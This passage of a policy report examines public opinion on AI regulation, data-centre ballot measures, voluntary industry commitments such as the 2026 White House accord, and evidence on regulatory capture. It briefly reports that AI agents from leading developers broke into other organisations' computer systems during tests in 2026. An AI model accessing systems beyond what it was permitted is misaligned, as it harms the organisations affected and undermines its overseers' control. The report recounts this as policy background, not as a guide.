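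Some of the successful measures were severe. Trenton, Ohio, banned data centres above 25 megawatts with 80% of the vote (WVXU, *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*, 2026). A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it (The New Republic, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026, citing an analysis by MultiState). Voters in Piqua, Ohio, also removed three city commissioners who had approved a data centre for Meta (WOWO, *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*, 2026).

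These were mandates in the full sense, because voters read a specific rule and approved it, and in Piqua they dismissed officials over the issue. But they concerned land use, and the reasons people gave were mostly local. In Ohio, WVXU's reporter heard most about electricity bills, but also about noise, pollution, water and officials' secrecy about the projects. When the August survey asked people nationwide to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. One of them wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is close to the argument for frontier rules. Still, answers about local effects outnumbered those expressing distrust by about four to one.

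Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, thinks that data centres represent larger concerns, including voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI. The survey gives this only limited support, since none of the main reasons its researchers report was about jobs, although fear for jobs could well explain some of the general distrust. CBS News did find that people who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose local data centres, while those who expect it to help are more open to them. But people can oppose a data centre without opposing AI. Angela Huffman, who organised against one in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, told WOWO that she was not against AI in general.

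The places that voted on data centres do not represent the country. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) points out that data-centre regulation was not on most ballots. It tended to reach the ballot where residents had organised against a project. Eleven of Ohio's measures were bans, and they won about 73% of the vote on average, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. An October poll by Ohio Northern University found that 55% of adults across the state opposed a data centre in their community, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Part of that gap comes from people with no opinion, who count in the poll's percentages but not in the vote share. The rest probably reflects stronger opposition in the communities that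 held votes.

Local votes against data centres show that people in both parties will defy the AI industry when it affects them directly. In the August survey, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed data centres in their communities. Legislators who regulate AI companies have less to fear from voters than the industry's wealth might suggest, but they can't cite these votes as support for audits or incident reports. A city's ban on data centres does not change how a developer tests its models, and the developer can usually build somewhere else.

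### Whether public support authorises strict rules

Supporters of strict regulation can build an argument from this evidence:

1. Most people want AI regulated and put safety ahead of innovation.
2. Their support is stable and crosses party lines.
3. Legislators should provide what a stable majority wants, unless it violates somebody's rights.

Therefore legislators have the public's authority to impose strict rules on frontier developers.

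In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, the better-informed respondents were more favourable to regulation than the rest. This weakens one objection to the first premise, that the public knows too little for its preferences to count, because knowledge should have reduced support for regulation if ignorance had produced it. The survey tested knowledge with three multiple-choice questions, one of which asked whether Anthropic, Maersk, Rio Tinto or Allianz is known for developing AI. The 23% or so who got all three right put safety ahead of innovation about as strongly as the others and had a stronger preference for government over firms.

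Knowing the name of an AI company does not equip anyone to choose between an audit and a licence, though. The gap between safety and innovation varied with social position but not with knowledge. It was 8.5 points smaller among people with a university-level education, a high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. Legislators who spend their time with well-paid professionals may therefore underestimate how many voters put safety first.

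Agreement bias, the tendency to say yes to whatever a pollster proposes, is a more serious problem, and statements like "AI requires regulation" invite it. Respondents in the experiment also rated each proposal from 1 to 7. Lundgren and Tallberg estimate that the least popular combination, a national innovation rule written by firms, still scored about 4.46, while the most popular scored 4.81. They take ratings above the midpoint as a sign of broad support for regulation, but agreement bias would produce the same pattern. However, the preference for safety also appears when respondents had to choose between two proposals and so could not agree with both. That preference was slightly stronger among the 61% of respondents who passed an attention check.

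Trade-offs are the hardest of these difficulties for supporters. Safety ranked above innovation in the experiment, but participants didn't have to decide how long a delay to a new medicine was worth accepting. Some polls do include a trade-off. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that promotes American competitiveness in AI, asked Americans to choose between keeping safety and data-security rules even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The sponsor had no obvious reason to want that result. But "more slowly" is vague and suggests no hardship, and support might fall if the question mentioned a six-month wait or higher prices.

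The second premise is partly right. Respondents in surveys from 2023, 2025 and 2026 tended to favour regulation, and left-right ideology made no clear difference in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. But the surveys asked different questions, so they can't show that support has held steady. Lundgren and Tallberg expect support to rise and fall with people's sense of danger, as attitudes to nuclear power did after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The exit polls were taken a few months after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, and concern may fade if no further incident follows.

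Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would go too far, because they don't establish how strict the rules should be. Someone who prefers safety to innovation could be satisfied with published test results or could want a ban on superintelligence. The evidence supports the more modest claim that legislators who adopt disclosure or audit rules are not forcing them on a reluctant public. Nearly every poll contradicts the claim that voters want AI companies left alone. A public mandate for licensing or a ban would need better evidence, either from polls that describe the rule and its drawbacks or from citizens who have had time to study both.

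A legislature doesn't need a mandate for every rule it makes, since authorisation and accountability are enough to make a law democratic. When Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, few voters had a view on how much capital banks should hold. The lack of a mandate is an objection to a politician's claim to have one, but not to the law itself.

The midterms produced few plausible claims to a mandate on frontier AI. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, has one of the better claims because he called for a pause in AI development. But he also centred his campaign on opposition to local data centres, so the result doesn't show how many of his voters wanted the pause and how many wanted to keep a data centre out of their neighbourhood.

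## Voluntary commitments as an alternative to law

Since Lundgren and Tallberg found only a slight public preference for government rules over company rules, supporters of legislation can't rely on distrust of companies. They need to show that companies' own rules fall short, and the promises developers have made since 2023 offer some evidence.

### What self-regulation does well

Self-regulation means rules that a company or industry sets for itself and can change on its own. It can be fast. Six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety on September 29, 2026, less than eleven weeks after Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in the same month as that attack, but no developer has to comply until 2028.

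The people who write a company's rules know its models, so they can tie a safeguard to an ability that a test revealed last week, when a regulator may not yet have heard of the test. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches, pursue aims other than minimising legal risk, and keep one set of practices across countries with different laws. Legislators can then write the practices that work into law, as California did with developers' safety frameworks.

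The drawback of voluntary commitments is that a legislature may wait while companies experiment. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model the interaction between companies, activists and a regulator over time, and find that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. A delay does little damage if the harm in the meantime is small or reversible, but whether this is true of frontier AI is disputed.

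### When a promise binds

A promise constrains a company that cares only about money if breaking it costs more than keeping it. Suppose keeping the promise costs *c*, outsiders would notice a breach with probability *p*, and a breach that they noticed would cost the company *L* in lost customers, staff and political goodwill. The company keeps its word when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

If delaying a release costs a company 10, and outsiders would notice a skipped delay half the time, the company's loss from being caught, *L*, has to exceed 20 for it to keep its promise to delay. Secrecy lowers *p*, the chance that outsiders notice. Vague wording lowers *L*, because the company can deny that it broke its promise. A company is therefore most likely to keep a promise when the promise is specific, outsiders can check whether it was kept, and breaking it would lead to a large loss.

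A company can also withdraw the promise. It may lose some goodwill, but nobody can accuse it of a breach afterwards. Even a precisely worded voluntary commitment therefore constrains a company only to the extent that withdrawing it would hurt the company. A company can't withdraw from a statute, though it can lobby for repeal.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September and Apple followed in July 2024, but xAI did not join. Wang and colleagues checked what all 16 signatories had done.

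The commitments were too vague to score as written. In one, for example, companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, which deal with misuse. Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and wrote a test for each. A company got the point for its trust and safety team if it named the team publicly and documented that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. The researchers used only material that the companies had published by the end of 2024.

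Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, compared with about half if each had scored by coin toss, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from ambiguous wording in the commitments, so a company that signed them could have been just as unsure what it had promised.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The table gives results for the four signatories this report counts among the leading developers.

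| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find dangers) | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| Sharing information about risks | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 17% or 23% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
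| Public reporting | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 55% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| All 30 indicators | 83% | 80% | 77% | 67% | 53% |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them has the model. There are two average scores for weight security because Wang and colleagues give the data company Palantir 0% in one place and 100% in another. Both averages are poor, but they include companies that largely don't develop models and so have few weights to protect. The 92% average for marking AI-generated content, by contrast, is misleadingly high because companies that make no audio or image models received full marks. The eight companies that do make them averaged about 84%.

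A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence and does not show that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security might score badly because it withholds details that could help a thief. Companies may also lack the authority to reveal what they have shared with a government.

The scores can also overstate companies' compliance, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

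The scores also don't show whether the promises changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's practices were already closer to the commitments. The best-supported criticism is that the White House designed the commitments without a way to check what companies did.

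Some of this has changed since the end of 2024. Several companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and since January 2026 California's SB 53 has required large developers by law to meet parts of the commitments on public reporting and model security. The signatories had said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covered the same issues, so they expected law to replace the commitments, as SB 53 has partly done.

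OpenAI and Anthropic had full marks for red-teaming, yet in summer 2026 their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The indicators covered whether a company tested its models and for which dangers, but not whether it could run the tests safely.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was more demanding than anything in the White House commitments, but Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0 of the policy on February 24, 2026. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

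Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development and the world may end up less safe. Like the objection about rivals abroad, this argument has force against a long pause but little where the harm comes only from the developer's own systems, as it did when Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computers.

Critics object that a pledge to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company. While safeguards keep up with the models, the company gives up nothing by keeping the pledge, so its record of doing so shows little about how it would act under pressure. The new condition also depends on what Anthropic considers a "significant" lead. Leading developers often overtake one another, so the condition may rarely hold, and it is least likely to hold when competition is most intense.

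Anthropic deserves some credit for revising its promise openly instead of breaking it quietly. But the revision makes other developers' promises look less dependable, since those developers face the same competition and can withdraw just as easily. SB 53 would not have prevented the change, because it lets a developer remove a pledge to pause from its framework as long as the developer publishes and justifies the change.

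The company argues that pausing alone would be futile because its rivals would carry on. This argument supports legislation, because a rule that binds all developers would remove the objection, at least among those within the legislature's jurisdiction.

### The accord of September 2026

The chief executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its two pages. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

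- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including the dangers of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the whole arrangement and receives the reports.

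The accord is better targeted than the 2023 commitments because it concerns companies that train and deploy frontier models. Its use of external auditors also makes breaches easier to detect. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither sets up a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose a lenient auditor. The audit reports go to a committee of the company's own board, so the public may never see an unfavorable one.

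Much of the accord's wording is also loose. Two companies could both claim "robust internal controls" while doing very different things. The most specific term in the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) is that the controls should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Outsiders can sometimes observe such a failure without the company's help, as Hugging Face did in July.

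A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty under it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. General law might still apply in some cases. If a company told customers that independent auditors had approved its models when no audit had taken place, the FTC or a state attorney general could treat that as deception. But a company that openly abandoned its audits would not have deceived anyone.

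The administration could also punish a company informally. It buys AI systems, and in June it used export controls against Anthropic. A developer might therefore hesitate to leave an accord the president signed. But that pressure depends on what the president wants at the time, and he could just as easily excuse a company he likes, so enforcement would not be accountable.

### Experiments on whether promises forestall law

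Even a weak promise could benefit a company if it persuades people that a law is unnecessary. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this with voters, environmental activists and government officials in the United States.

The experiments covered six environmental issues, including bluefin tuna, plastic packaging and neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that may kill bees. Participants first said whether the government should impose a strict rule, usually a ban. They then imagined that companies had voluntarily taken a smaller step and answered again. The researchers varied how much the companies did and how many took part. In the modest version of the insecticide programme, manufacturers only offered farmers free training in safe use. In the demanding version, they also stopped selling to farmers whose crops attract bees.

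The researchers measured support for the strict rule on a scale from 0 to 100. Each participant in the groups below considered three issues, and the ranges cover the average changes on the first, second and third issues, according to Malhotra and colleagues' 2018 *Supporting Information*.

| Group | All companies join a demanding programme | All companies join a modest programme | Half the companies join |
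|---|---|---|---|
| 2,374 members and supporters of Audubon, a bird conservation group | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −3 to −1 |
| 1,722 people who had signed a climate petition | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | −1 to +1 |
| 923 government officials | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | −2 to +1 |

A survey of 1,708 members of the public found the same general pattern, except that respondents did not distinguish demanding programmes from modest ones. Activists and officials had given companies a few points' more credit for demanding programmes. The difference is worrying because a company could reassure voters with a modest programme.

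In a second survey of 608 officials, support for regulation fell further as more companies took part: by roughly 3 points when half did, 5 when three-quarters did, 8 when 95% did and 13 when all did. In their 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues reported an effect "only when nearly all companies" took part. In the published article, they wrote more cautiously that the effect was strongest when all companies joined.

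These shifts do not necessarily mean that companies fooled anyone. If every fishing company stays out of 40% of the waters where bluefin tuna live, a ban on selling the fish becomes less necessary. The participants also had to assume that companies would keep their promises, whereas people who hear a real promise from an AI developer have to judge whether the developer will keep it.

Dana and Nadler (2019) give reason to doubt that promises generally reduce support for law. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, they studied practices such as selling cage-free eggs and found that a company's announcement of a change could increase public support for a law requiring it. The effect depended on people's political orientation. One likely reason their result differs from that of Malhotra and colleagues is that Dana and Nadler asked about making the companies' own practice compulsory,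 whereas Malhotra and colleagues asked about a rule that went far beyond what the companies had offered. A supermarket that has already switched to cage-free eggs shows that such a law is workable, but free training for farmers doesn't show that they can do without an insecticide.

*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) reports two experiments with over 2,800 participants, based on real company programmes. Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for bottle-deposit laws. The pledges improved the company's image but did not make people more likely to follow its advice on the law. Walmart's programme on neonicotinoids raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100.

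Kim and colleagues also found signs of two opposing effects behind that small change. People who read about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to oppose regulation, which was associated with more support for regulation. They also thought the problem was already being solved, which was associated with less support. When the researchers repeated Malhotra and colleagues' test of an industry-wide programme, they found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had absorbed the information, support fell by less than 2 points.

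This failed replication is a good reason not to expect large effects on the public. It is weaker evidence about officials, whom Kim and colleagues did not test. The evidence on officials is also limited, because only 9% of those invited to the first survey completed it, and about three-quarters of the respondents worked in local government, which has little role in decisions about frontier models.

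### What carries over to AI

An industry-wide promise is easier to arrange in frontier AI than in fishing or food packaging, because a handful of companies train most of the leading models. The accord covers all five American developers that New York's 2025 bill was aimed at. If broad participation reassures people, the accord should be more reassuring than the 2023 commitments, which xAI had not joined. Chinese developers have not joined the accord, but American voters and officials may not count them when judging whether "the industry" has acted.

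Voters are also less able to judge an AI company's promise than one about eggs or plastic, because they cannot see whether the company's controls work. If they failed to distinguish modest from demanding programmes on familiar subjects, they are unlikely to do better with model evaluations. A new accident, however, could quickly undo any reassurance the promise gave.

The 2023 commitments did not stop California, New York and Illinois from passing laws. Congress has passed no comparable law, but it has been slow for many reasons, and nobody can know what it would have done without the commitments. After signing the accord, Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. He had opposed new rules before the accord, so it probably gave him a better argument for his position rather than changing his mind.

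The experiments suggest that the accord's effect will depend on the law under discussion. The accord could make the problem look smaller and so weaken demand for a licence or a ban, both of which go well beyond its terms. But it could help an audit law, because the companies have already agreed to audits and would struggle to call them unworkable. The accord acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A bill containing the same four layers, with published results and a penalty for non-compliance, would add little to what the signatories have promised, but they would no longer be free to stop.

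## Regulatory capture and who is heard by regulators

Any bill that turned the accord into law would pass through committees and perhaps an agency, and the companies it covered would talk to both. Officials need those conversations because the companies know far more about their models than anyone else does. But a company also has a financial stake in the result, and it may persuade officials to write a rule that suits the company better than the public, an outcome usually called regulatory capture.

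The economist George Stigler gave the classic statement of regulatory capture in 1971, writing that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Dickinson quotes this line in his case against new technology laws and argues that capture happens because a few companies collect the gains from a badly designed rule while everyone else shares the costs. Suppose a loophole is worth $20 million to each of five developers and costs each of 300 million citizens one dollar. The public loses three times what the companies gain, but each company has enough at stake to pay for many lobbyists, while hardly anyone will spend time fighting over a dollar.

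### When influence becomes capture

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter proposed a strict test for claims of regulatory capture. Anyone alleging capture must define the public interest in terms that others can dispute, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry's actions plausibly caused much of that shift. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, condense this into two conditions: an outcome against the public interest, and industry influence that produced it. Successful lobbying that improves a rule is therefore not capture, nor is a bad rule that officials devised without industry influence.

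Counting the changes that companies request and get can overstate how far they have captured a regulator. Suppose companies ask for 100 changes to a draft and get 60. If the regulator would have made 45 of those anyway, because its own staff or consumer groups wanted them too, the companies caused only 15. If 10 of the 15 corrected technical mistakes, only five could count as capture. Those five might still matter most, so a critic also has to examine what they change.

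The test is hard to apply to a real law such as New York's RAISE Act. The final version has much lower maximum penalties than the 2025 version and seems to have lost its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, so the law clearly moved towards what developers would prefer. Whether it also moved away from the public interest depends on whether the earlier version was a good idea, which is open to dispute. The state also wanted to match California, so a critic would need evidence that the cuts came from lobbying instead.

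The public interest is especially contested in AI. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 goals, including preventing harm, innovation and competitiveness. Someone who puts innovation first may welcome a weaker audit requirement that someone who puts safety first would call capture.

### Keeping rivals out or keeping rules weak

Stigler's theory concerns industries that welcome regulation because it keeps competitors out. A legal requirement that costs $5 million a year equals 0.025% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, but a quarter of revenue for a start-up with $20 million. A big developer could therefore support a burdensome law and benefit overall. Later scholars added the opposite case, in which an industry gets a rule weakened, delayed or dropped.

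Critics accuse AI developers of two kinds of regulatory capture, which would produce different laws. Dickinson expects new laws to entrench the largest technology companies, while *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry that escapes regulation with governments' help.

| Feature of the law | If companies want to keep rivals out | If companies want weak rules | State frontier laws |
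|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Low enough to cover new entrants | High, or so narrow that few models qualify | 10^26 operations |
| Small firms | Same duties as large ones | Exempt | Exempt from the heavier duties below $500 million in revenue |
| Duties | Costly whatever the firm's size, such as a licence | Vague, voluntary or hard to enforce | Mostly disclosure, under a framework that the company writes |

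The charge of weakness fits the state laws much better than the charge of exclusion does. It fits Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act even better, because that section would exempt smaller developers from state disclosure rules without subjecting them to federal ones.

However, a legislator who was not influenced by lobbyists might choose the same thresholds, to spare small firms or because the evidence for stricter duties is thin. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommends ways of revising them as the technology changes. An exemption for small firms is therefore weak evidence of capture. The evidence would be stronger if efficiency gains let dangerous models fall below a threshold and the industry then blocked attempts to lower it.

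A weak law can also exclude rivals. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, which costs them little and forces competitors to catch up. SB 53 partly fits this description because it made developers' existing frameworks compulsory, though only for companies with large revenues.

An accusation of capture can itself be a lobbying tactic. The LessWrong forum entry *reverse regulatory capture* applies that phrase to industry interests that complain of capture in order to oppose regulation. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some companies whose accusations seem self-serving. A self-interested accusation can still be true, but it should have to meet Carpenter's test like any other. Dickinson's preference for fewer laws does not protect against the related risk that developers powerful enough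 to bend new laws to their advantage may also be powerful enough to prevent laws that the public needs.

Groups outside the AI industry could also gain undue influence over a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the economic interests of lawyers, media companies, the healthcare industry and many others. These groups might press for rules that protect their incomes and present those rules as protecting the public. The public could lose as much from this as from capture by the AI industry itself.

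### How companies reach officials

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. Interviewees looked at a table of ways industries influence policy and said which were most relevant to AI.

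Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews. A company sets the agenda when it influences which problems officials discuss and which solutions seem normal to them. Interviewees mentioned warnings about an "AI arms race" with China, workshops where companies tell policymakers which risks matter, and companies' habit of steering discussion into technical detail, where they have the advantage. Interviewees also mentioned companies' own safety policies, which can become the template for a law, as they did in California.

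Thirteen interviews covered advocacy, meaning direct contact with officials at meetings, dinners and hearings. Industry has far more people to do this than anyone else. Wei and colleagues cite the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. That year, 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with industry.

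Ten interviews covered academic capture, in which companies influence officials through scholars those officials trust. A company can fund and promote researchers who already agree with it, so it doesn't need to pay anyone to change their mind. Researchers who need a lot of computing power also often depend on companies for it.

In nine interviews, people described information management, in which a company controls what officials learn. One example was OpenAI disclosing less about GPT-4 than it had about earlier models. Companies can also publicise selected examples of responsible use to make regulation seem less necessary.

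Interviewees disagreed about the revolving door, the movement of people between government and industry. Some saw no major problem yet, while others expected one as soon as there were rules to interpret. Two interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became involved with the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act. The final Act still covers general-purpose models but relaxes some duties for open-source ones, so it is unclear how much he achieved.

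These counts show how often interviewees mentioned a channel, which may differ from how much it changes policy. People who have just read a list of channels also tend to talk about the ones on it. Most of the interviewees did not think that American AI policy had been captured. The majority worried that capture could lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of those three thought developers had no reason to build barriers against rivals because they had not yet commercialised their products successfully. The leading developers now have large revenues to protect, so that argument no longer holds.

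Claims about safety can also help a company set the agenda. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument by Yew and Judge (2025) that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms. An official who hears about a company's elaborate tests may well decide that a law can wait, much as officials in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments became less keen on regulation when companies promised to act. But a critic who says a safety claim undermined oversight in a particular case would need evidence that officials dropped or softened a binding rule because of it.

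### Looking for capture in the news

Birhane and colleagues looked for capture in news reports. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months, and the team used their discussions and earlier research to list 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, bribery, hype and "ethics washing". Two researchers then labelled each of 100 articles. Of these, 25 came from a collection the experts had made and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

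They recorded 249 instances of the mechanisms. They also found 49 articles with arguments that, in their view, served to justify capture. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15).

The labels were hard to apply. Working separately, the two researchers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44 and entirely different ones for 35. They settled their differences through discussion, but another team might well have chosen a different final set.

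The results also depend heavily on which articles the team chose. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3% of those from Reuters. The team found at least one mechanism in 89 of the 100 articles, but it had picked articles about AI regulation, so this figure can't show how common capture is.

Many of the 27 mechanisms would also fail Carpenter's test, because they can occur without any change in policy. A company that breaks copyright law disobeys the law without changing it, and hype changes policy only if officials act on it. The team also counts complaints about inconsistent rules among the arguments that justify capture, yet some rules are inconsistent. CCIA's complaint about age checks that clash with privacy rules is fair, even though CCIA is a trade group.

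Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or identify what causes it, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. Their list is more useful as a guide to where investigators might look.

### Who writes to American agencies

Before an American federal agency issues a binding rule, it generally has to publish a draft, invite comments from anyone and consider them. Some scholars fear "information capture", in which companies submit so much technical material that they gain control over the decision. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related federal dockets, the public files for proposed rules or requests for information. They used language models to help extract and classify the sources that each comment cited.

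Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. In a comment of typical length, the model predicts about 4 citations from a business and 9 from a civil society group, a ratio of 2.32 (95% confidence interval 1.83 to 2.95). University comments contained 2.4 times as many citations as business comments, and trade association comments 1.7 times as many. Companies may therefore be describing their own experience and leaving their associations to supply the legal and government sources.

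This is good evidence that companies are not overwhelming agencies with citations. Tran and colleagues also describe civil society groups as "honest brokers" who widen the range of options before officials. Their data can't support that description, because they did not examine how commenters used their citations, and a group can cite twenty sources that all favour the same policy. Self-citation was also common among organisations of every type. Just 38 commenters produced 55% of all self-citations, of whom 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

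The study leaves out most of the ordinary citizens who wrote in. Tran and colleagues removed 10,452 submissions shorter than two pages, at least 8,327 of them from individuals, along with near-identical comments from mass campaigns. They did so because short comments rarely cite anything and earlier research found that mass campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules. But these exclusions also leave out people who are trying to be heard, such as someone who writes one paragraph about losing her job to AI.

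The researchers also could not measure whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the dockets have not led to one. Businesses can also reach officials through lobbying, congressional testimony and the press, so they may not need to put much effort into comments.

Research on other federal rules shows that an agency's response to comments can be a misleading sign of who influenced the rule. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love (2026) of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023. When agencies cited a comment, they made no accompanying change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. They often cited comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them. Love explains this as a way to build a record that will stand up in court. Other studies, however, have found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules.

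*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta et al., 2026) also studies submissions to the US government about AI. According to Tran and colleagues, the paper uses topic modelling, which groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. This method might show, for instance, that artists write mostly about copyright and companies about competition with China, but it can't show which of them officials listened to.

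### Consultations in three countries

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares how Australia, Colombia and the United States consulted the public on AI. The table adds a rough comparison with each country's population.

| Country | Subject | Submissions | Per head of population | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Responsible AI | 510 | 1 per 50,000 people | Individuals, 36% of published submissions |
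| Colombia | Ethical and sustainable adoption of AI | 73 | 1 per 700,000 people | Academics, 58% |
| United States | Models that anyone can download | 326 | 1 per million people | Individuals, 74% |

None of the three governments advertised its consultation widely. Aaronson and Moreno also found that officials did not appear responsive to comments and failed to establish a dialogue with the people who sent them.

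Low turnout does not prove that officials ignored the public, because a consultation collects arguments rather than votes, and a few hundred submissions may contain most of the arguments worth hearing. Firms and trade associations sent only 12% of the American comments, which doesn't fit a simple story of industry domination.

The outcome of the American consultation shows why influence is hard to prove. Many anonymous individuals argued for open models, and in July 2024 the agency advised against restricting them for the time being. But Meta, which published its models for anyone to download, wanted the same thing. The agency may have listened to the individuals, to Meta or to neither. Tran and colleagues report Carpenter's argument that a rule's agreement with one group's preferences does not establish capture.

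California's working group on frontier AI handled feedback better. Bommasani and colleagues published a draft in March 2025 and invited comments. Their final report in June summarised the criticisms and the changes they had made, so respondents could at least see what had become of their advice.

### What better evidence would look like

None of these studies traces a rule change back to an industry request and then examines whether the change harmed the public. A researcher could do this for a law that went through several published drafts, such as the RAISE Act, by dating each change and comparing it with what companies and other groups had requested beforehand. The most informative changes would be those that only companies wanted.

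A researcher who compares public comments with final rules would still miss requests that companies made in private. This may be one reason computational studies of comments on federal rules have found, in Tran and colleagues' words, "at best weak associations" between what commenters request and what final rules contain. For now, the evidence shows that the AI industry has much more access to officials than other groups do, but not that it has captured the frontier laws.

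### Remedies

More disclosure would make this kind of research easier. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that transparency alone would curb industry influence, and one thought that mandatory disclosure of meetings with lobbyists would help only slightly. A list of meetings doesn't show what a company asked for, so officials could also publish any wording that companies or campaign groups propose. Anyone could then compare it with the final text.

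Publicly funded technical expertise would make officials less dependent on companies for information. Wei and colleagues suggest full funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that develops technical standards, and public investment in AI infrastructure. An agency whose engineers can test a model themselves is harder to mislead about what a safeguard costs or whether it works. Without such engineers, officials may file the reports that SB 53 requires without questioning them. Companies sometimes offer to pay for technical posts in government, but that leaves officials relying on advisers paid by the industry.

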